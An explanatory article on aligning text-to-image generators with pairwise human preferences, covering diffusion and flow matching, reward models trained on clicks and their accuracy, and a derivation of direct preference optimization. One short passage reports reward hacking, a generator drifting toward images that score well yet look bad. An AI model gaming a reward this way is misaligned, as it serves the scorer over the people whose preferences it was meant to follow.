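# Aligning image generators with pairwise human preferences when the reward cannot be differentiated

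## Image generators, pairwise choices and the missing gradient

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned images, and it learns to imitate them, including the dull and badly framed photographs. Preference alignment is further training that moves the generator towards pictures people like. This training usually uses pairwise choices, in which a person reads a prompt, looks at two generated images and clicks on the better one.

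The hard part is turning that click into a change to the network. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A gradient lists, for each of the network's parameters (its adjustable weights), the rate at which some measure of success would change if that parameter moved slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation that led to the result, so each operation needs a usable derivative, and a click doesn't have one. Whether a derivative has to be missing, and at which operation, depends on how the generator makes an image and on what substitutes for the person.

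### Diffusion

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins with destruction: take an image $x_0$ and mix in Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve), a little more at each step $t$, until at step $T$ practically nothing of the image remains. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. Nobody has to simulate the steps one by one, because a single formula jumps to any noise level:

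$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. Its output $\epsilon_\theta$ is a guess at the noise, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The denoising loss is the squared error of the guess:

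$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

The training program added the noise itself, so it has the right answer for every example. The training loss can be differentiated, but it doesn't measure which pictures people prefer.

Sampling runs in the other direction. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$. At each step the network guesses the noise, some arithmetic on the guess gives the mean $\mu_\theta$ of a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise $z$ (at every step but the last):

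$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t z$$

Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution, with the network setting the centre and a schedule setting the width $\sigma_t$. Many systems run the whole process on a compressed representation, then use a separate decoder to expand the result into pixels. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, describes this as iterative generation followed by direct decoding.

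### Flow matching

Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, trained the network to predict a velocity. In the common straight-line version, training draws an image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$ and joins them by a line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A point moving along this line has velocity $x_1 - x_0$, and the network $v_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ learns to predict this velocity by minimizing squared error. (Lipman and colleagues count time from noise to image; here, as in diffusion, $x_0$ is the finished image.) Many lines cross the same point at the same time with different velocities. Minimizing squared error makes the network predict their average, as Chen explains, and that average is enough to transport the noise distribution to the image distribution.

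To sample, start at noise and follow the velocities back to $t = 0$ in finite steps:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\; v_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 at $t = 0.5$ and the network outputs a velocity of 0.8. A step of 0.25 takes the pixel to $0.5 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.3$. The procedure adds no fresh noise. It solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that fixes how a point moves at every instant, so the starting noise determines the whole image.

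Flow matching and diffusion models differ more in their usual samplers than in their networks. Diffusion models can also be sampled deterministically, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flow-GRPO* how to add randomness to a flow matching model's sampling without changing the distribution of its images at any noise level. They needed the randomness because reinforcement learning works by trying variations and seeing which ones score well.

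### The probability of a finished image

Much of preference alignment amounts to making some images more probable and others less. That raises an awkward question, namely how probable a given image was in the first place. For a diffusion model the answer is

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

Every factor in the product is easy. Given $x_t$ and the $x_{t-1}$ that followed it, the Gaussian formula gives the log-probability density of the step exactly:

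$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

One run of the network gives $\mu_\theta$, and the rest is subtraction and squaring. The integral is hard to compute because it covers every sequence of noisy images that could have ended in $x_0$. With a thousand steps, each sequence contains a thousand intermediate images, all as large as the final one. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided the integral by treating each denoising step as a decision with its own exact probability and never computing the probability of the whole image. Other alignment methods for diffusion models also work at the level of individual steps.

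The likelihood is intractable for a diffusion model's noisy sampler, but *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) shows that the deterministic sampler allows an exact likelihood calculation. This sampler follows an ODE, and a computer can track how the ODE stretches and squeezes space. The log-density changes along the path at a rate equal to minus the divergence of the velocity (the sum, over all pixel values, of how fast each one's velocity changes with that value). The same holds for flow matching. Evaluating one image this way is feasible, but training on the result would mean solving the ODE again at every update, which *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) describes as potentially prohibitive for large models.

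### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $c$ and two images made for it, the chosen image $x_w$ (the winner) and the rejected image $x_l$ (the loser). It does not record how much better the winner was, or why.

To get from choices to numbers, nearly all the work in this field assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each image has a score $r(c, x)$ and that the probability of choosing image $a$ over image $b$ is a logistic function of the difference:

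$$P(a \succ b \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,a) - r(c,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two images score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people choose the first image 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, since only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and may differ for every prompt, so comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a picture of a dog scoring 1.2 is better than a picture of a bridge scoring 0.9.

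Fitting the scores means minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big)$ over many pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person clicked on the first image and 1.17 if they clicked on the second. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is $0.69 - 1 = -0.31$ for the expected click and $0.69 - 0 = 0.69$ for the surprising one. The surprising click therefore moves the scores more than twice as far. A person's click has no derivative, but it enters the formula only as a fixed label, so the loss can still be differentiated with respect to the scores.

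### What the generator is supposed to maximise

With a score in hand, the obvious goal would be to make images that score as high as possible. In practice the standard objective is expected reward minus β times KL:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the average score over a set of prompts and the images the generator produces for them. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the generator from before alignment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained generator's own images. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained generator often makes images that the reference model would rarely make.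 The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on language models, and both also apply to images. A fitted score is accurate only near the kind of output that people compared, so a generator whose output moves far from it can get high scores that don't reflect people's preferences. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it a generator maximizes its score by producing the single highest-scoring output every time.

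The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal generator reweights the reference model:

$$p^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible images, equally likely under the reference model, with the scores 1.2 and 0.4 from before. The ideal generator produces the higher-scoring image 52% of the time at β = 10 and 69% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it produces the lower-scoring image only about once in 3,000 samples.

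The penalty protects variety only weakly. A generator that drops half of the reference model's range and keeps the other half in its old proportions has a KL of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. For a diffusion model, the KL between finished images is as intractable as their probabilities, so practical methods sum the KLs of the individual Gaussian steps, which gives an upper bound.

### Four things called "non-differentiable"

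Maximising the reward term by backpropagation requires two differentiable steps, one from the generator's parameters to the image and one from the image to the score. Papers use "non-differentiable" when either step fails this requirement, but the two failures have different causes and remedies.

A person's click is the clearest example of a reward that cannot be differentiated, because there is no formula for it. An experimenter can alter an image slightly and ask again, but the person will usually make the same choice and occasionally the opposite one.

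Programs, by contrast, do compute a reward from the pixels. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to reward a generator for drawing the right number of objects. If the prompt calls for four cups and the detector finds three, the reward is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Small changes to the pixels leave it at 0.75 until a fourth cup crosses the detector's threshold and the reward jumps to 1. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. JPEG file size, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used, has the same problem because compression rounds values and file size is measured in whole bytes. Engineers can often substitute a smooth reward, such as the detector's confidence instead of its count. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used gradients to train generators for both compressibility and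 object detection.

Language models that accept images can also supply the reward. Black and colleagues had one such model, LLaVA, describe each generated picture, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. *FocusDiff*, a 2025 system, breaks the prompt into questions and averages a model's answers, each scored from 0 to 1. When the model is available only through a company's interface, the caller receives text or a number but no derivatives, though the company might be able to compute them. When the weights can be downloaded, the only remaining obstacle is that the written answer consists of discrete words. One can avoid this by using the probability the model assigns to "yes", which is a smooth function of the pixels.

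In the last case, the gradient is lost in the generator, not the reward. Some image generators work token by token, as language models do. They represent a picture as a sequence of entries from a fixed visual vocabulary. The network outputs a probability for every possible next entry, and sampling picks one. A small change in the parameters shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the sampled entry either stays the same or switches to another, so the first link breaks even if the score is perfectly smooth. In *X-Omni* (2025), for example, a fixed decoder turns the sampled tokens into an image, and only the image receives a score. The break occurs because the tokens are discrete, not because they are generated in sequence, since Chen also describes hybrids that generate continuous-valued tokens one after another, each by a small diffusion process.

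Token-by-token generators have the compensating advantage that the probability of a complete token sequence is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which the network has already computed. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) therefore treats reinforcement learning on them as a natural extension of its use on text. It finds diffusion and flow matching harder because their standard deterministic samplers lack the randomness that exploration needs. Backpropagation, however, is easier with diffusion and flow matching, because the link from parameters to image is intact in both. A diffusion step is a smooth function of the parameters once the noise $z$ is fixed, and a flow matching step is smooth without fixing any noise.

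The remaining kind of reward, and the most common, is a neural network fitted to people's clicks. Such a reward model computes a score from an image's pixels and a prompt using differentiable operations, so its gradient with respect to the image is usually available. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on one such model, PickScore, using only the score, while Clark and colleagues backpropagated through it. A click has no gradient, but a model fitted to clicks usually does, so ignoring that gradient is a choice. Clark and colleagues consider it a poor one because, where analytic gradients are available, "using reinforcement learning discards useful information". That information may be about what people want, or only about what the reward model happens to score highly.

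There are three ways to use the pairs to improve the generator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, making the generator favour each winner over its loser by more than the reference model does. Reinforcement learning with a black-box reward scores images made by the generator and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, using only the value of the score. Backpropagation through a differentiable reward treats the sampler and the reward model as one computation and passes the gradient of the score back through it to the generator's parameters.

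## Reward models trained on human choices

Reinforcement learning and backpropagation both need a score for images that nobody has judged, and a reward model trained on people's past choices provides it. The score's usefulness depends heavily on whose choices the developers collected and on what the network could already recognise in images before this training.

### The datasets of 2023

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a data company and trained them with a written guide. For each prompt, an annotator rated four to nine images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them from best to worst. The reward model's loss uses only the rankings. Ranking nine images yields 36 pairs, and two months of work on 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 pairs. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what users had typed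 into an image generator.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, wanted to collect choices from people who had a picture in mind. They built a web app in which users typed a prompt, received two images and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. They also tried versions without a tie button, including one that showed four images at a time, and found that users were more engaged and raters agreed more with two images and a tie option. The version of the dataset in their paper has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

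Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, went back to paid annotators, on the grounds that anonymous web users are hard to check. They also pointed out how unevenly Pick-a-Pic covers its prompts: 34.9% of its examples use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. DiffusionDB had a different problem. About 28.5% of its prompts contain "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists, and 15% name a single artist, Greg Rutkowski. A generator that never met those words in training can't respond to them, so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. Their 57 contractors made 798,090 choices on 433,760 images, which came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. (The abstract calls these 433,760 "pairs", but the paper's own counts add up to that many images.)

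### From a click to a score

PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, starts from CLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with captions. CLIP has two encoders. One turns the prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), the other does the same for the image, and the score is the inner product of the two lists times a learned constant $T$:

$$r(c,x) = T\; E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

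Both embeddings have length one, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In practice, the cosines for two images of the same prompt are close together, and multiplying by $T$ widens the gap. Suppose $T$ is 100 and the cosines are 0.212 and 0.204. The scores are then 21.2 and 20.4, and the difference of 0.8 gives the first image a 69% chance of being preferred. Without $T$, the difference would be 0.008 and the chance would be 50.2%.

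Training adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings of chosen images move closer to those of their prompts and the embeddings of rejected images move away. The angle between an image and a prompt embedding, which originally measured how well a caption fits a picture, then also reflects people's taste. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks a prettier image than CLIP does, sometimes one that follows the prompt less closely.

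ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network for images and captions, and combines the text and image features before a small network turns them into a score. It is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs from each ranking. The model overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues had to freeze some of its layers. Accuracy rose slowly with more data, from 63.1% with 1,000 training prompts to 65.1% with 8,000.

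A tie has no winner, so PickScore needs a more general loss. Let $p = (p_1, p_2)$ be the user's answer, written as (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a choice and (½, ½) for a tie. The model's prediction and the loss are

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{r(c,x_i)}}{e^{r(c,x_1)} + e^{r(c,x_2)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of $\hat p_1$ by $e^{r(c,x_1)}$ gives $\sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big)$, which is again the Bradley–Terry probability. For a clear choice, the loss is $-\log \hat p$ of the winner, as before. For a tie, it is zero only when the two scores are equal. In the 69% example, the loss for a tie is 0.08 and its derivative with respect to the score gap is 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19, so training moves the scores slightly closer together. Kirstain and colleagues also gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred, so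 that a few popular prompts wouldn't dominate. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, is another CLIP model trained on clear choices with the same kind of loss. All three models have a usable gradient, and Xu and colleagues immediately used their model's gradient in a method called ReFL.

### Accuracy and human agreement

Reward models are usually tested by the share of held-out pairs in which they give the higher score to the image people chose. ImageReward scored 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. This is close to the rate at which Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other. Two annotators gave the same answer on 65.3% of pairs on average, and two of the researchers did so on 71.2%.

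A reward model can match people's choices more often than two people match each other's. Suppose opinion on every pair of images splits 78 to 22. Two people picked at random then agree $0.78^2 + 0.22^2$, or about 66%, of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a random person's choice 78% of the time. A model fitted to many people's clicks can learn which image most people prefer, and HPSv2 seems to have done so. On Wu and colleagues' test set, it was right on 83.3% of pairs, while single annotators matched one another on 78.1% and matched the group's averaged ranking on 85.0%.

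HPSv2 gets 65.7% on ImageReward's own test set, practically the same as ImageReward, so the 18-point gap between their scores does not mean that HPSv2 is that much better. The pairs in Wu and colleagues' test set are easier, because many of them compare a weak generator with a much stronger one. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of the pairs comparing GLIDE, an early diffusion model, with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 62.1% of those comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without the agreement rate on the same pairs.

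Kirstain and colleagues reported that PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' answers, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing, on a metric that allows for ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. The model predicts a tie when $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers chose on separate validation data. Guessing can score above 50% because of the half points. For example, always predicting a tie earns half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every real tie.

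Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, and explain that it predicts a user's choice between two images better than other people can without knowing what the user intended. The human annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, saw the prompt and both images, as the model did. The correct answer was the choice of the person who wrote the prompt, who may have put only part of their idea into words. The result doesn't mean that PickScore judges pictures better than the users whose choices it predicts. Its margin over the annotators is also small, and with 500 pairs in the test set, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

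### Larger backbones

CLIP and BLIP are small by current standards. Newer reward models start from vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2-VL-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and adds a small network that turns its internal features into a score.

Ma and colleagues also collected a new dataset, HPDv3, with 1.17 million pairs. It adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs as an upper bound on quality, and choices that users of the commercial generator Midjourney made among their own images. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair outside the Midjourney portion, and they trained only on pairs where confidence in the majority exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless clicks, but also the close calls on which a reward model might most need guidance.

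Another change concerns the score itself, which becomes a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, both of them outputs of the network. The probability that image 1 wins is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1;\mu_1,s_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2;\mu_2,s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

With means of 1.2 and 0.4 and no spread, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image is 69%. With a standard deviation of 2 on each score, it drops to about 60%. The network can therefore make a less confident prediction about a hard pair without moving the two means closer together, and a surprising label on such a pair has less effect on its training.

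Ma and colleagues report 76.9% accuracy for their model on HPDv3's test pairs, against 65.3% for HPSv2. In an ablation, they retrained the model with one part changed at a time. CLIP fitted to the new data reached 63.5%, a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the seven-billion-parameter version reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss. The Gaussian score added another 0.6 points, and 2.2 points on the Pick-a-Pic test set. Most of the improvement evidently depends on a large backbone, and using a vision-language model isn't enough by itself.

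Other groups built reward models for a wider range of tasks. VisionReward covers images and video with a separate model for each. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a single model that judges generated images, generated videos, and written answers to questions about images and videos, and found that training on these tasks together improves performance on them. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a successor that writes out a long chain of reasoning before giving its verdict.

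Clicks also go out of date. A reward model trained on the output of 2023's generators learned from few images like those of 2026, and the generator it is helping to train keeps changing too. *HPSv3++* (2026) addresses this by making the score depend on how capable the generator is and how far its training has gone. It combines newly labelled pairs from stronger generators with unlabelled images from training runs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains its reward model on about five million votes on the output of more than 100 generators, cast by visitors to the Arena leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026.

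### Whether the score depends on the prompt

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in most of these models that more pairs of the same kind may not fix. It reversed the usual test by giving each model one image and two prompts, only one of them correct. A model passes if it gives the correct prompt the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial positions, ImageReward got 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%. On Winoground, where both captions mention the same things in different arrangements, the three scored between 54% and 57%. HPSv3 did better, with 85.9% on WhatsUp and 66.9% on Winoground.

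Su and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, by using the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether an image was good for the prompt. It scored 97.0% on WhatsUp and 83.4% on Winoground. They conclude that training on human choices had weakened HPSv3's visual perception. Part of the gap may have another cause, because they assume HPSv3 was built from Qwen2.5-VL, whereas Ma and colleagues say they used the older Qwen2-VL. But when Su and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on ImageReward's pairs, its visual perception also declined. Training fewer parameters or averaging the trained weights with the original ones barely helped.

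The likely reason lies in the pairs. Two images made for one prompt usually differ in polish as well as in correctness, so a network can predict many clicks from polish alone. To see why a different kind of pair would help, split the score into a part $a(x)$ that depends only on the image and a part $m(c,x)$ that measures how well image and prompt match. For one image $x$ with a correct prompt $c_w$ and a wrong one $c_l$,

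$$r(c_w,x) - r(c_l,x) = \big[a(x) + m(c_w,x)\big] - \big[a(x) + m(c_l,x)\big] = m(c_w,x) - m(c_l,x)$$

When a pair consists of one image with a correct and a wrong prompt, the image's general appeal cancels, and only how well each prompt matches the image can reduce the loss. Su and colleagues made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets, for example by replacing "a black mug with red liquid" with "a red mug with black liquid", and added them to ImageReward's pairs. The resulting two-billion-parameter model predicts human choices on ImageReward's test set about as well as HPSv3 (66.3% against 66.8%) and is much better at telling a correct prompt from a wrong one.

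### Scores from inside the generator

A generator that can draw four cups on a table must represent cups, tables and quantity in its layers. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such representations to build a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which works on compressed images called latents. It adds a tiny amount of noise (a weight of 0.005) to a finished latent before feeding it to the generator, because the generator was trained on noisy input. It then takes the activations from four of the generator's 38 layers, averages each over the positions in the image, and passes the result through a small network that outputs a score. The whole model is trained on HPSv3's mixture of training data with the Bradley–Terry loss.

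The table shows Yang and colleagues' figures for the percentage of pairs that each model predicts correctly. The Pick-a-Pic row uses the metric that gives half points for ties.

| Test set | CLIP, no preference training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
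| HPDv2 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| HPDv3 | 48.6 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 | 77.6 |

HPSv3's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic is disputed. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8%, while Yang and colleagues got 65.1% from the released model with the official test procedure. If the lower figure is right, PickScore still leads on its own test set three years later. DiT-Reward leads HPSv3 by less than one point on the other three test sets, so accuracy is little reason to prefer it, but speed may be one. When the generator in training uses the same latents, DiT-Reward can score them without decoding them into pixels, and it runs 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3.

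A reward model that reads latents can also score an image before it is finished. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) attached 32 extra tokens to a frozen generator. These tokens gather information from the generator's layers without changing its output, and a small network turns them into a score at any stage of denoising. During training, both images in a pair get the same noise, and the loss is set for less certain preferences at higher noise levels. The rankings within pairs come from existing reward models such as HPSv3, which themselves imitate human choices, so those models' mistakes can pass to the registers.

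Feng and colleagues tested these scores at a noise level of 0.8, where the latent is 20% image and 80% noise. Across four benchmarks, the registers' scores matched human choices on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for DiNa-LRM, an earlier model of the same type. HPSv3 and ImageReward, which scored the finished images, reached 74.8% and 65.3%. Much of what people will like or dislike about an image is apparently already determined at this noise level.

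### One image at a time or two side by side

All the scores in the table are pointwise, meaning the model rates each image on its own and two images are compared by subtracting their scores. A pairwise judge takes both images and returns a preference. UnifiedReward can work either way, while RewardDance, another recent reward model built on a vision-language model, only makes pairwise comparisons, according to the overview in *Think Before You Score* by Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026).

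Small differences between images are easier to spot side by side, and Bai and colleagues' results hint at the value of comparing images directly. Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, was right on 59.4% of pairs from MMRB2, a 2026 benchmark, when it scored each image alone, and on 64.5% when it appears to have compared the two directly.

Bai and colleagues designed their own Thinking Reward Model to recover that sensitivity in a pointwise score. The model writes a checklist suited to the prompt, answers yes or no to each item, and then gives a score. They trained it on about 48,000 annotated examples of image generation and editing, then refined it with some 4,000 preference pairs. During refinement, a Bradley–Terry reward drove scores towards the two ends of the bounded scale, because it keeps growing as the gap between winner and loser widens, even when their order is already right.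 So they had the model evaluate each image eight times and rewarded an evaluation only if its score fell on the correct side of the other image's average by a margin of 0.05, with no extra reward for a wider gap.

The finished Thinking Reward Model reached 67.9% on MMRB2, ahead of HPSv3 with 60.2% and UnifiedReward with 59.8%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro beat all of them with 74.4%. Scores are much closer on the older GenAI-Bench benchmark: 71.2% for the Thinking Reward Model, 70.8% for HPSv3, 67.9% for UnifiedReward and 73.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. HPSv3 scored 76.9% on its own test set but only 60.2% on MMRB2, which is another reason not to trust accuracy on a single benchmark.

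The order in which two images are shown can change a pairwise judge's answer. Bai and colleagues showed three vision-language models pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 65.8% of the time in either order, but it changed its choice on about a quarter of the pairs when the order was swapped. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to compare each new image with a fixed reference image for the same prompt, once in each position, and counts only the verdicts that are the same both times.

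Comparing images in pairs takes a lot of compute during training. Bai and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt when they trained one image generator by reinforcement learning. A pointwise model needs 24 evaluations to rank them. A pairwise judge needs 276 comparisons to cover every pair, or 552 with both orders, and may still fail to produce a ranking because its verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparing each image with one reference in both orders cuts the number to 48, but a win-or-lose verdict can't separate two images that both beat the reference.

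A pairwise judge that outputs a probability of winning can still pass a gradient back to both images. Bai and colleagues trained their generators with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through a written verdict or the number at the end of the Thinking Reward Model's checklist.

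## The case for training directly on preference pairs

Supporters of training directly on preference pairs prefer not to use a reward model. They argue that the pairs already record which image should become more likely and which less likely, so fitting a reward model to them adds work and a new source of error.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that a good reward model is expensive to build because it takes a large dataset, a suitable architecture and a lot of manual tuning. Building one that penalises deformed bodies, for example, would mean collecting many deformed and normal images for the same prompts, then training a network to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues knew of no reliable automatic way to judge hands, so they needed people to look at the images anyway.

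The other complaint about reward models is that a generator trained to raise a score can drift towards images that score well and look bad. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reward hacking, along with the scorer's own biases, as a reason to avoid external reward models. A generator that trains on a fixed set of pairs makes no images during training, so it cannot search for ones that fool a scorer.

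### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues worked out direct preference optimization (DPO) for language models, and Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, restate it for images. It starts from the usual objective, expected reward minus β times KL, whose ideal solution reweights the reference model. Written out in full, that solution is

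$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}, \qquad Z(c) = \int p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}\,dx$$

The normalising constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why $p^*$ is the best possible generator, solve its formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any generator $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[r(c,x) - \beta\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$$

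The last term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ maximises the objective.

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it averages over every image the reference model could make. DPO gets around this by using the formula in the other direction, to express the reward in terms of the ideal generator:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

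An image's reward is β times the log of how much more probable the ideal generator makes it than the reference model does, plus a constant that is the same for every image of that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

$$r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}$$

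The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the unknown $p^*$ with the generator in training, $p_\theta$, and minimise the negative log-probability of the choice that the person made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\Big)$$

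The earlier example of two equally likely images with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 shows that this works. At β = 1, the ideal generator makes the better image 69% of the time and the other 31%. The log-ratios are $\log(0.69/0.5) = 0.32$ and $\log(0.31/0.5) = -0.48$, and their difference is 0.8, exactly the gap between the scores. The log-ratios don't give the individual scores, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them.

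DPO therefore has a kind of reward model, the log-ratio between the generator and its frozen copy, which researchers call the implicit reward. DPO does not need a separate network to compute it.

### From image probabilities to denoising errors

The loss requires the probability of a finished image, which is intractable for a diffusion model's noisy sampler. Wallace and colleagues found a substitute for this probability in 2023 and named the method Diffusion-DPO. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) retraces the steps from the original probability to the substitute.

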